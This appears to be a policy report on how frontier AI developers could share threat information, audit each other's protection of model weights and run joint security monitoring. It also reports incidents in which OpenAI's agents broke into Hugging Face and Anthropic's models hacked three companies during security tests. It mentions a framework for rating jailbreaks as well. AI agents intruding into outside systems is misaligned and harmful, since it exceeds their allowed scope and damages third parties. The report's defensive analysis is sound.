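The sharing has not stopped distillation. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. This does not prove that the sharing failed, because distillation might have spread faster without it. Much of the distillation Reuters described was less ambitious than copying a frontier model. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the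 Straits Times article that carried the review, notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities but can preserve selected skills in a smaller system.

*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) also describes distillers buying other people's conversations with the models. This method may leave few suspicious accounts to detect. If a distiller buys old conversations from a legitimate customer of C, A's description of fraudulent accounts won't help C find the leak.

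China's commerce ministry disputes that distillation is an attack. In September it called the American accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that distillation has legitimate uses and says that developers routinely distill their own models. It objects to fraudulent accounts and copying that violates its terms of service.

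### Does the agreement protect model weights?

In principle, the agreement could help C stop a state from stealing its weights. The threats category includes attempts to access a model without authorization, and C may use what it learns to look for intruders and repair its own systems. If A found that attackers had broken in through a software supplier that C also uses, A could warn C under the agreement.

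However, most of what the Forum has publicly described concerns misuse. Its examples of vulnerabilities are mostly ways around a model's safeguards, and the guidance and datasets it built from shared information deal with risky prompts. Distillers also normally use the same service as any customer. The Forum reported in February that members had shared security vulnerabilities, but it did not say whether these were in the models or in the companies' networks. Of the 18 issue briefs it listed in September 2026, only two have titles about security practices, one general and one on AI agents. Titles are crude evidence, and members would have good reasons not to disclose an attempted theft. Still, nothing the Forum has published shows that the agreement has helped a member protect its weights.

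In November 2026 the Forum released the first version of its newest project, a method for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. According to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score how much capability the jailbreak adds, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the method to CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. Five of the Forum's six members praised the method in its announcement, which included no statement from Meta.

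If A sends C 40 jailbreaks and C has three engineers available, they could use the ratings to identify which two would help a criminal break into a hospital and which produce little more than textbook advice. The method is still preliminary. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and is accepting public comments until December 21.

Better safeguards would make C's model harder to misuse, but they would not change the 40% chance of theft in the earlier example, and the thief could remove them. The Forum also describes the agreement as voluntary, and none of its published terms require C to fix a flaw it learns about.

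### Developers outside the agreement

The weakest frontier developer may not belong to the Forum. Grok was one of the four models the US government named in September as targets of Chinese distillation, but its developer, SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI), is not a member. The agreement therefore covers the developers of only three of the four models. Anthropic has not named the other AI developers with which it shares indicators, so SpaceX Super Intelligence may receive them separately.

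The membership rules probably don't exclude C for lack of capability. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer could trail the leaders by most of a year and still qualify. But the Forum also asks for a proven commitment to safety and a willingness to contribute to its work, according to its *Membership* page. These conditions make it easier for members to trust one another, but they favor companies that already take safety seriously. If C has neglected safety, it is therefore least likely to be admitted, even though that is when it most needs A's warnings.

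A small developer must also show that it has the expertise and resources to build frontier models or deploy them at scale, and many could not. If their models are well behind the frontier, their exclusion matters mainly for misuse, since criminals could keep using a jailbreak on them long after the Forum's members had blocked it on their own models.

Telling the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax how Anthropic detects distillers would help them evade detection. Most models from Chinese developers are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so warnings about theft would mainly help these companies protect unreleased models.

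In February 2026 the Forum announced that it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with nonmembers, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this expansion in May, and in June Meserole told Congress about the same six members and mentioned no outside participants. Neither the Forum's list of publications in September nor its November announcement mentioned a pilot. One may be running quietly, but the Forum does not appear to have announced its start or any results.

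Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all members of the forum, plan to create a separate standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its standards could require more of C than a voluntary sharing agreement does, but only if C adopted them.

Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on relationships that already work would be faster. The slow progress of the federal AI-ISAC supports his point about speed. But the Forum runs one of the channels he wants to strengthen, and as far as the public record shows, that channel still reaches only six companies. A federal center open to any developer could warn C even if the Forum would not admit C.

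## Mutual security audits

A mutual security audit would let members of the Frontier Model Forum check whether another developer's defenses would stop an attacker. Members can already warn that developer about an attacker, but the Forum has described no way for them to check the developer's defenses.

### Three ways to organize an audit

In a peer inspection, security engineers from developers A and B visit developer C and look for faults themselves. With a common assessor, one firm, or several from an approved list, carries out the same assessment at all three developers, and each accepts the others' results. In a required audit, a law or contract requires C to hire an assessor and determines who sees the findings.

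| | Peer inspection | Common assessor | Required audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees C's defenses | Engineers from A and B | The assessor | The assessor, sometimes a regulator |
| What A and B learn | Almost everything | The result, and whatever else C releases | Whatever the law or contract lets them see |
| Who usually pays | All members, through dues and borrowed staff | C | C |
| What follows a failure | Pressure from peers | C lacks a certificate that others ask for | Fines or a lost contract |

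Engineers from A would know what to look for, because they defend the same kind of system against the same thieves, but they would also see inside a competitor's business. A common assessor avoids that problem, but if C pays for its own assessment, it may shop around for a lenient firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to prevent this, along with disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a developer. It also calls for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

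Developers learn little about a peer's security when a lenient assessor passes it. Suppose, using invented figures, that A and B think there is a 50% chance that C's defenses are weak. A strict assessor passes 95% of well-defended developers and 20% of weak ones, so a pass lowers that chance to about 17%. A lenient assessor passes the same 95% of well-defended developers but also 80% of weak ones, so a pass lowers the chance only to about 46%.

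### Nuclear plants and peer inspection

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Their problem was similar to A and B's. An accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and regulators against all the others, however well run.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team combines INPO staff with experienced people on loan from other operators. They spend around two weeks watching the plant's employees work, reading maintenance records and asking questions, and they discuss with the plant's managers the faults they find. INPO then gives the operator's chief executive a report and a rating from 1, the best, to 5. The operator commits to repairs, and the next team checks whether it made them.

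INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but the industry's chief executives learn how one another's plants did, so a bad rating is embarrassing. It is also expensive, because the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The other operators share the cost of a large claim, so they have a financial reason to care too.

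Peer pressure can be severe. In 1987 federal regulators shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO told the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner, that management was to blame, and the company's top executives left within months.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the two decades after INPO's founding, and plants ran for much more of the year. An industry-wide improvement that large probably included many of the worst plants. It is unclear how much of it INPO caused, because federal regulators also became stricter after Three Mile Island and stronger operators later bought plants from weaker ones. INPO also missed some serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor vessel's lid over several years, which neither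 INPO nor federal inspectors had caught.

The biggest obstacle to copying INPO is competition. In 1979 most US utilities sold electricity in their own territories and did not compete for customers, so an inspector from another utility had little use for what he saw. An engineer from A who spent two weeks inside C, however, could learn a lot that would be useful to A.

### Car suppliers and the shared certificate

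A dashboard supplier may hold drawings of unreleased cars from several competing carmakers. Each carmaker wants to know that its drawings are safe, but if each sent its own auditors, the supplier would answer much the same questions several times a year. To avoid this repetition, the German car industry introduced the Trusted Information Security Assessment Exchange (TISAX) in 2017. The ENX Association, an industry body, runs it.

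The supplier first registers with ENX and states which sites the assessment will cover and what kind of information it needs to protect. It rates its own practices against the industry's list of security requirements, then chooses and pays an ENX-approved assessment firm. For less sensitive information, the assessor mainly checks documents and interviews staff remotely. For very sensitive information, such as a secret prototype, the assessor visits the site. If the assessor finds faults, the supplier writes a plan to correct them, and the assessor later checks the fixes. The supplier then receives a label that normally lasts three years.

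The supplier decides who sees the result. Through ENX's online exchange, it can show one carmaker only the label and give another a more detailed report, without showing anything to a competing dashboard maker.

Carmakers can refuse to send drawings to a supplier without a TISAX label, so the least secure suppliers must improve or lose business. That should raise the minimum level of security, but no published study appears to compare thefts from suppliers before and after TISAX. A label also shows only that a supplier met the requirements at the time of its assessment, which may have been almost three years ago.

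Frontier developers could quite easily copy the way TISAX releases results. C could take one assessment and show the certificate to A, B, its insurer and a government customer, giving some of them more detail than others. The incentive would be harder to copy, because A doesn't buy anything from C and so can't threaten to stop.

### Card payments and the power of contract

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) dates from 2004. Five competing card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, set up a joint council in 2006 to maintain it. The standard sets rules for how any business that handles card data should protect it, for example by encrypting card numbers sent over public networks.

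The networks enforce the standard through a chain of contracts. Visa's rules bind the bank that processes a store's card payments, and the bank's contract binds the store. Every year, a large retailer hires an approved assessor to inspect its systems and write a report for the bank. Most small shops only fill in a questionnaire about themselves. If a store doesn't comply, the network can penalize the bank, which usually passes the cost on to the store, and in the worst case the store can no longer accept cards.

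This pressure raised reported compliance. Visa said that more than three quarters of the largest US merchants had demonstrated compliance by the end of 2007, up from a small minority two years earlier. Many of them did not stay compliant. Verizon, whose assessors check many such businesses, found that only 28% of organizations maintained full compliance in 2019, down from 55% in 2016.

Passing did not always prevent theft either. Heartland, a payment processor, passed its assessment before criminals stole more than 100 million card numbers from it in 2008. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers. These cases suggest that A and B should not treat an annual pass as proof that C is safe for the year. The standard may still be useful, because weak stores might have lost even more without it.

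Of the three systems, PCI DSS gives the worst performers the strongest reason to comply, because a store that can't take cards may go out of business. Frontier developers have no equivalent of the card networks, unless their large customers, insurers or cloud providers decide to take on that role.

### What AI developers have agreed to

AI companies have accepted several kinds of outside checks since 2025, but most of these concern how models behave rather than how well the companies protect model weights.

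| Arrangement | Does it examine protection of weights? | Do rivals see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, 2025 | No | Yes, the two companies ran the tests and published findings |
| Embedded evaluators, pledged September 2026 | Not in the plans announced so far | Only what the evaluators publish |
| External auditors under the White House accord, due by December 31, 2026 | The accord doesn't mention it | The accord doesn't require it |
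| Annual audits under Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Yes, against the developer's own published practices | A summary and a redacted report |

The closest developers came to peer inspection was in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for problems such as cooperation with harmful requests. Each relaxed some safeguards so that the other could test the underlying model. Felstead thinks the main benefit of such tests is catching dangerous behavior that a developer's own tests would miss. The same reasoning applies to security, because a rival's engineers may know a route into a developer's network that its own engineers never considered. But a security inspection would require much more trust than the 2025 tests, in which neither company had to show the other an unreleased model or let the other's staff into its network.

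**Embedded evaluators** are outside researchers who work inside a developer for weeks or months. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give such evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic agreed to give six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment team. METR can publish an analysis of risk levels, incidents or company practices, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The deal excludes user data, legal information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories set in advance.

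OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations on November 16. The four organizations will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, whether a large training run produced bad behavior, how good OpenAI's own tests are, and what happens inside the models. None of these assignments covers theft of model weights. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have far less access than an employee. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, for example, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

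A common assessor must work for several rivals, and AI companies worry that embedded staff could carry secrets to a competitor, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One idea under discussion in October was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If such a ban covered whole organizations, no single organization could audit several companies at once. METR has since reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban probably applies to individuals at most. One organization could then send separate teams to different companies and hold the teams to the same standard.

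Auditors' financial ties to the companies are another difficulty. Anthropic named Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work itself. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. If Accenture audited C while earning money from A, B might doubt both results.

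**The White House accord** of September 29, 2026 is a voluntary agreement that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump. Each company promised to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls work. These controls monitor what models can do and whether they break into systems they should not enter. Under the text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the companies do not promise to give rivals a copy of the report.

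According to CNA, the White House announced on December 3 that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and would aim to have the board committees review compliance by January 31, 2027. The auditors are supposed to monitor model safety. A company could also ask its auditor to examine how well it protects its weights, but the accord doesn't require this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and critics complained that its language was vague. Still, the accord covers xAI, which is outside the Forum. The signatories also agreed to meet and set common standards, which could include weight security.

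**Illinois SB 315** is the only one of the four that legally requires an audit and covers weight protection. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the framework to describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. An independent auditor must check each year whether the developer has complied.

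The law addresses some of the problems that arise when companies hire their own auditors. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. It is unclear whether a joint business group like Anthropic's with Accenture would count as a financial interest. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

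Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, so A and B could read C's. They might not learn much, because C may remove whatever it must to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, which could include every specific fault in its defenses. C must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Regulators might see no more than A and B do. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report.

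The auditor also measures C mainly against C's own framework, so C may pass by keeping weak promises but should fail if it delivers only half of the strong protection it promised. The law applies only to companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It might not cover a new company with an excellent model but few customers.

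A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These are small amounts for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model, and it might worry more about the publicity.

Developers may also have trouble finding auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage at first, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack experience with formal audits. One alternative is a government assessor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government could assess them faster and more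 independently than a new private industry could.

### An audit of developer C

Suppose A, B and C agree that each must be able to protect its weights from cybercrime gangs and dishonest employees, and that they will accept one assessor's findings. This standard is lower than keeping out a determined state, so C could pass and remain vulnerable to the thief in the earlier example. Meeting the standard would still be progress if C can't yet stop an ordinary criminal.

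The assessor first asks C for a list of every place where it keeps weights, including training computers, servers that handle customer requests, backups and copies that researchers made for experiments. It compares the list with C's storage records in case C has forgotten one. It might find, for example, an unlisted old backup that 60 engineers can open. The assessor then checks who can copy the weights, whether a second person must approve the copying, and whether C cuts off employees' access when they leave.

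Documents alone can't show that the defenses work. C therefore creates a decoy, a file as large as the real weights but full of random numbers. Over a weekend, testers with an ordinary researcher's account manage to send it to a computer outside the company. C's security team notices on Monday.

The assessor can do all this without opening the real weights or knowing how C trained its model, what C charges or who its customers are. It does need to know that unreleased models exist, since they may be the ones most worth stealing, so it will probably learn something about C's release plans. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

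A and B need much less information:

| Information | Assessor | C's board | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with the date and the sites covered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of serious open faults and repair deadlines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the faults are and how to exploit them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network plans, access lists and staff interviews | Yes | On request | No |
| Unreleased models and release plans | Only where necessary | Yes | No |

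In this case A and B would learn that C failed and must repair two serious faults within 60 days, but they would not learn about the backup or the decoy. The assessor could use a standard form with no space for comments, to avoid revealing details by accident, and could leave its notes at C's offices. If one fault were in software that A and B also use, C could warn them separately under the Forum's sharing agreement.

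Even a bare "fail" is sensitive, because a thief could use it to choose which company to steal from. A and B should limit the result to a few people who need it, such as their security chiefs. Publishing only the passes would not help much, since anyone could see which of the three companies was missing.

After 60 days the assessor repeats the failed tests. Suppose the backup is gone and C's alarms now stop the decoy within minutes. C passes, but the pass should have conditions, because a test from March doesn't cover a data center that C opens in May. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings lapse automatically when important assumptions behind them stop being true, and that auditors combine periodic reviews with continuous monitoring.

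C might also hide something. One proposal sets out four levels of assurance, which show how far an auditor has relied on the company's own statements. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The assessor in this example found a backup that was missing from C's list, but might not find one that C had deliberately concealed.

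If C fails an audit and refuses to make repairs, A and B could stop sharing sensitive information with it, though excluding it from the group might raise antitrust problems. Other companies and agencies may have more influence over C. An insurer could charge it more, as the nuclear operators' insurer does with badly run plants. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits from the AI companies they buy from. If C earned much of its revenue from government contracts, it would have much the same reason to repair its defenses as a dashboard maker that needs a label to keep its customers.

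## Shared security operations and help during an attack

In the audit described above, testers copied a decoy file out of developer C's systems over a weekend, and C's security team did not notice until Monday. C still needs someone on duty on weekends, and developers A and B could help with that if the three companies ran some of their defenses together.

### What developers could run together

A joint monitoring center watches its members' networks around the clock. C's machines would send it records of who opened which files and which outside addresses they contacted. Suppose one of C's storage servers starts sending a lot of data to an unfamiliar address at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Software at the center raises an alert, and an analyst checks whether C had planned a backup for that hour. It hadn't, so she phones C's engineer on call, who cuts the connection. Sending a one-terabyte file of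 model weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, so a call at 3:15 could save the weights, but an email read on Monday would be too late.

An ISAC passes on what its members report, so C has to notice an attack before it can report one. A monitoring center examines C's records directly and can find an intruder C has missed, then search for the same intruder at A and B. An ISAC and a monitoring center can work together. According to Indiana University (2025), the universities' joint monitoring center, OmniSOC, formally aligned its work with their ISAC in 2025 but remained a separate organization.

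Members could also pay for a shared team of testers who attack each company's systems in turn, with its permission. If the testers get into A through a backup service, they can try the same route at B and C that week. C would gain specialists it might struggle to hire, but it would still need engineers to fix the flaws they found.

A, B and C probably share some suppliers too, such as cloud companies and contractors who write training examples. A bad supplier can expose many customers at once. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. If members vetted suppliers together, one thorough examination could replace three shallow ones. They could share what they learn about a supplier but decide separately whether to buy from it, since a joint refusal would raise antitrust questions.

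Shared defensive tools require less trust, because A doesn't need to see into C's network to give C a program that blocks bulk copying of weights. C then has to install the program, adapt it and keep it running.

Finally, members could lend one another staff during an attack. An investigator from A who has dealt with a state's hackers before might save C several days. But she would arrive after the attacker, so she could help evict an intruder who is still looking around but couldn't undo the theft of files already copied out.

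Monitoring would probably help C most. C might lack the people to use a threat feed, but a center does most of that work by matching indicators against C's records and discarding false alarms. C would handle a few phone calls a month instead of thousands of alerts. If C couldn't spare anyone even for that, the center would need to post some of its own people at C.

### Universities, power companies and banks

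Indiana, Northwestern, Purdue, Rutgers and Nebraska-Lincoln launched OmniSOC in March 2018, according to the Big Ten Academic Alliance's *OmniSOC* (2018). Indiana University runs it. Campus Technology's *Sharing Threat Intelligence in Higher Ed* (2020) reports that members send their records to OmniSOC, where analysts search the combined records. When an attack on one university comes from a particular internet address, analysts can therefore look for that address at all the others.

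In a presentation to prospective members, OmniSOC put the typical cost of its core service at about $81,000 to $98,000. It estimated that a university would spend about $689,000 in the first year to build its own center and about $600,000 a year afterward. The estimate is based on four engineers covering all 168 hours of the week, which leaves no time for holidays or illness, so the university's real cost could be higher. But this is a sales comparison, and it leaves out commercial monitoring services, which might also be cheaper than a university's own center.

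OmniSOC requires each member to assign someone to deal with alerts. A university with nobody suitable can hire a quarter to a half of an OmniSOC employee's time for about $41,000 to $83,000 a year. A similar rule would suit C well, because C would have to name the person who answers the phone and would be offered someone if it had nobody.

*24x7x365 Security Operations Monitoring* (2023), published by OmniSOC member Virginia Tech, reports that the university's systems produced more than 6 million intrusion alerts in a 30-day period in early 2023. These led to 16 incidents of medium or high severity, six of which OmniSOC raised. That is a useful contribution, but one month of data from one university can't show how much damage OmniSOC prevented.

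Small members also depend on large members staying. ResearchSOC's *Small colleges and universities* says small colleges benefit because OmniSOC searches for threats across all members, including big research universities with stronger infrastructure. Of OmniSOC's five founders, only Indiana was on its member list in early 2026, although the list may have been incomplete.

The US electricity industry lends staff instead. Power companies have long sent repair crews to one another after storms, and they extended the idea to cyberattacks after a large exercise in November 2015 and an attack on Ukraine's grid a month later. To join the Cyber Mutual Assistance program, a company signs a nondisclosure agreement and names a senior coordinator authorized to request and offer help. In an emergency, the coordinator can ask one member or all of them. No one has to respond, and the help is advisory and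 short-term, according to the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (*The ESCC's Cyber Mutual Assistance Program*). Joining is free, but a company that receives emergency help reimburses the helper's expenses. According to the American Public Power Association, members can also ask for help strengthening their defenses before an emergency, which is the kind of help C would need most.

The program grew from 146 members in about 2018 to more than 190 by April 2026, when they served over 85% of US electricity and natural gas customers, according to the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council. It does not appear to have published how often members lend staff or how well the help works. Control Global's *Cyber Mutual Aid for Electric Utilities* argues that the program doesn't work, partly because the attendance list for a workshop on it did not clearly include experts on the equipment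 that runs power plants. AI developers would need to include experts on the computers that train frontier models, since a good investigator of office networks may know little about them.

The comparison with storms is also imperfect because a hurricane in Florida leaves crews in Ohio free to help, while a cyberattack has no geographic limits and usually comes without notice. David Batz, then a security director at the Edison Electric Institute, a trade association of power companies, summed up a potential helper's worry as "Am I next?" In a group of 190 members, someone can probably spare an expert. But if the same government attacked A and C in one week, A would keep its best people at home, and C could ask only B for help.

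The banks' arrangement is closer to the AI industry in size and rivalry. Eight large US banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, founded a joint analysis center in 2016 (all listed in CyberScoop's *Big banks form new cyber resilience center*). Their security teams worked with the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI to find threats to the whole financial system. In October 2020 the center became independent of the banks' ISAC, took in energy firms and adopted the name Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (FS-ISAC, *FSARC to become ARC and expand focus on resiliency*, 2020).

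The center spent $9.93 million in 2023, slightly more than its revenue of $9.43 million, according to ProPublica's *Analysis And Resilience Center For Systemic Risk Inc*. An equal split of that spending among the Frontier Model Forum's six members would be about $1.7 million each, which any of them could easily afford. The center's value is harder to judge because its public descriptions cover its purpose but include little about results. It brings together companies that run the most critical systems, so it does little directly for a small, badly defended bank.

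The Energy Threat and Analysis Center brings analysts from its partner companies together with government experts at a national laboratory. It tries to reach weaker companies by sending the analysts' warnings to the whole energy sector, including utilities with very few resources. The center grew from four utility partners to 17 in five years, according to *Statement of Scott I. Aaronson* (2026). Aaronson was speaking for large power companies and asking Congress to strengthen the center, so his praise is not independent.

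### Nine days in July

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download AI models. The intrusion shows how a joint channel might help a victim that doesn't know who is attacking it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The attack takes place |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses it without knowing who was responsible |
| July 20 | OpenAI traces it to its own agents |
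| July 21 | OpenAI announces that it was responsible |

Hugging Face had records of the attack, and OpenAI had records of what its agents had been doing. No one connected the two until seven days after the attack ended. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement was poorly suited to making that connection because Hugging Face is not one of its six members.

A list of emergency contacts, like the electricity program's coordinators, might have been enough. On July 13 Hugging Face could have sent the times and network addresses to the security chief of every frontier developer and asked whether anyone recognized them. If OpenAI had searched its records at once, the seven days might have shrunk to one or two. But OpenAI needed four more days after the public disclosure, so searching its own records may have been the slow part, and an earlier message might have saved little time.

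A monitoring center could have done the search itself and perhaps raised the alarm on July 11, but only if it had received records of OpenAI's outgoing traffic. The agents were taking part in a test for which OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A company might well not send a center records from its test systems, and a center designed to keep thieves out might not look for attacks from a member.

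Borrowed staff could have helped Hugging Face contain the attack. But staff lent by OpenAI would have been investigating their own employer without knowing it. An assistance agreement could deal with this by requiring each company that offers help to search its own records first.

Joint work on testing might have helped more than a faster response. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. It said the test environment was left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Tests by two leading developers had now reached other companies' systems. A shared team could have checked both developers' test environments against the same list before each test, and the developers could have vetted testing partners jointly.

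### The center as a target

The main objection to a joint center is that a thief who breaks into it might get into every member. Using the invented figures again, suppose a center cuts C's risk of theft from 40% to 10% and leaves A and B at 5% each, but adds some risk that a thief uses the center to steal from all three.

| | No center | Center with a 5% chance of a break-in | Center with a 1% chance of a break-in |
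|---|---|---|---|
| At least one theft | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Theft from all three | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| Theft from A | 5% | 10% | 6% |

Even with a 5% chance of a break-in at the center, the center halves the 46% chance that a thief gets at least one model. The center's own risk would have to reach about 33% to cancel that benefit. If the three models are near substitutes, losing all of them is not much worse than losing one, so the group should want the center. A might still refuse to join, because its own risk doubles.

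The center's designers can reduce this risk in several ways, each of which has a cost.

**Local control** means that the center can warn C but can't change anything in C's systems. At OmniSOC, for example, analysts notify a member and explain what they found, and the member's own team responds, according to OmniSOC's *Core services*. A thief who took over such a center would gain information but couldn't use the center to copy files. One drawback is that C needs people on call. Virginia Tech, for instance, put its own security team on duty at night and on weekends. Local control also slows the response. Speaking for Google, Joyce warned in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026) that AI-driven attacks can move through a network quickly, while industry standards assume a human pace of response. As a compromise, C could let the center cut outgoing connections but change nothing else. A thief could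 use that power to disrupt C's business but not to steal its weights.

**Minimal data** means that the center receives only what it needs to spot an attack. OmniSOC requires summaries of network traffic, intrusion alerts, records of website lookups and activity records from critical machines. An AI center could work from similar records without holding any weights or passwords. The records would still show a thief how C's network is laid out, so the center should delete them quickly. OmniSOC normally keeps them for 30 days, but a center that did the same would have no record of how an intruder got into C three months ago. C could instead keep its own records and let the center query them, for example to check whether any machine had contacted a certain address. C would then have to maintain a search system, and the center might miss patterns that appear only across everyone's combined data.

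With **separate credentials**, each member issues its own accounts to the center's analysts and can cancel them at any time. A stolen password for an account at C would not open A's systems. This arrangement slows an analyst who is following one intruder through three companies, and it helps little if the thief controls the analyst's computer.

None of these measures prevents shared mistakes. If all three developers rely on the same detection rules, an attacker who gets past them at C can probably get past them at A. Members would therefore still need some monitoring of their own, which would reduce the savings. Virginia Tech's figures support this, since ten of the 16 incidents did not come through OmniSOC.

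### What frontier developers have announced

By the summer of 2026, companies including frontier developers had announced shared tools and joint funding. On July 27, Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promised to build and share open security tools. Lau and colleagues also list SpaceX, a frontier developer outside the Forum, as a participant. Nvidia argued that defenders need open tools, citing Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to contain the July attack.

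Meserole told Congress in June that the Frontier Model Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. That is about what the banks' and energy firms' center spends in a year, but research grants don't provide staff to guard C. Anthropic's Project Glasswing brings companies together to find flaws in important software, not to guard one another's weights. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) proposes joint environments in which federal agencies and frontier developers would test models against realistic cyberattacks. This would also leave C's own network unmonitored.

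As announced, none of these is a center that monitors several developers' networks or an agreement to lend staff during an attack. An assistance agreement would be easier to start than a monitoring center, because it needs little more than a contact list and a nondisclosure agreement and doesn't put any developer's records in a shared database. But it would help C less, because C would have to notice the attack first.

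## Why rivals hold back from trusting each other

A developer that notices an attack may decide not to tell its rivals, even if the law lets it share everything it knows, because it could lose customers, research secrets or a lawsuit by doing so. Companies in other industries have had the same problem. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident. Fewer than 10% said their company notified an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), though ISACs were only a few years old at the time.

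### What a developer can lose by sharing

A flaw that a company reports may leak before the company has fixed it. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two incidents from 2003 involving CERT, a government-sponsored center that collected reports of software flaws. A hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list. Next Generation Software Services, a security company, cut ties with CERT and accused the center of leaking the company's findings to potential competitors.

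Companies may overestimate this danger. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied large US technology firms that had early access to Anthropic's flaw-finding model through Project Glasswing. They more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, but the number that attackers exploited within a month did not change. However, companies usually publish a software flaw once a fix is ready. C might need months to repair a badly designed network, and until then thieves could use its report to break in.

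*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), a game-theory paper, concludes that hiding how a system works is generally worse for security than inviting widespread scrutiny. But a confidential report to a few rivals gets much less scrutiny than a published one, so C would bear some of the risk of disclosure without most of the benefit.

A report can also reveal what C is working on. If C warns A that someone tried to copy the files for a new training method, A learns that the method exists and that C considers it worth protecting. A could also use C's admission to win customers. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, point out that A has a related reason to keep quiet about its own discoveries. If A knows how to stop an attack and B doesn't, B's customers may move to A after the attack.

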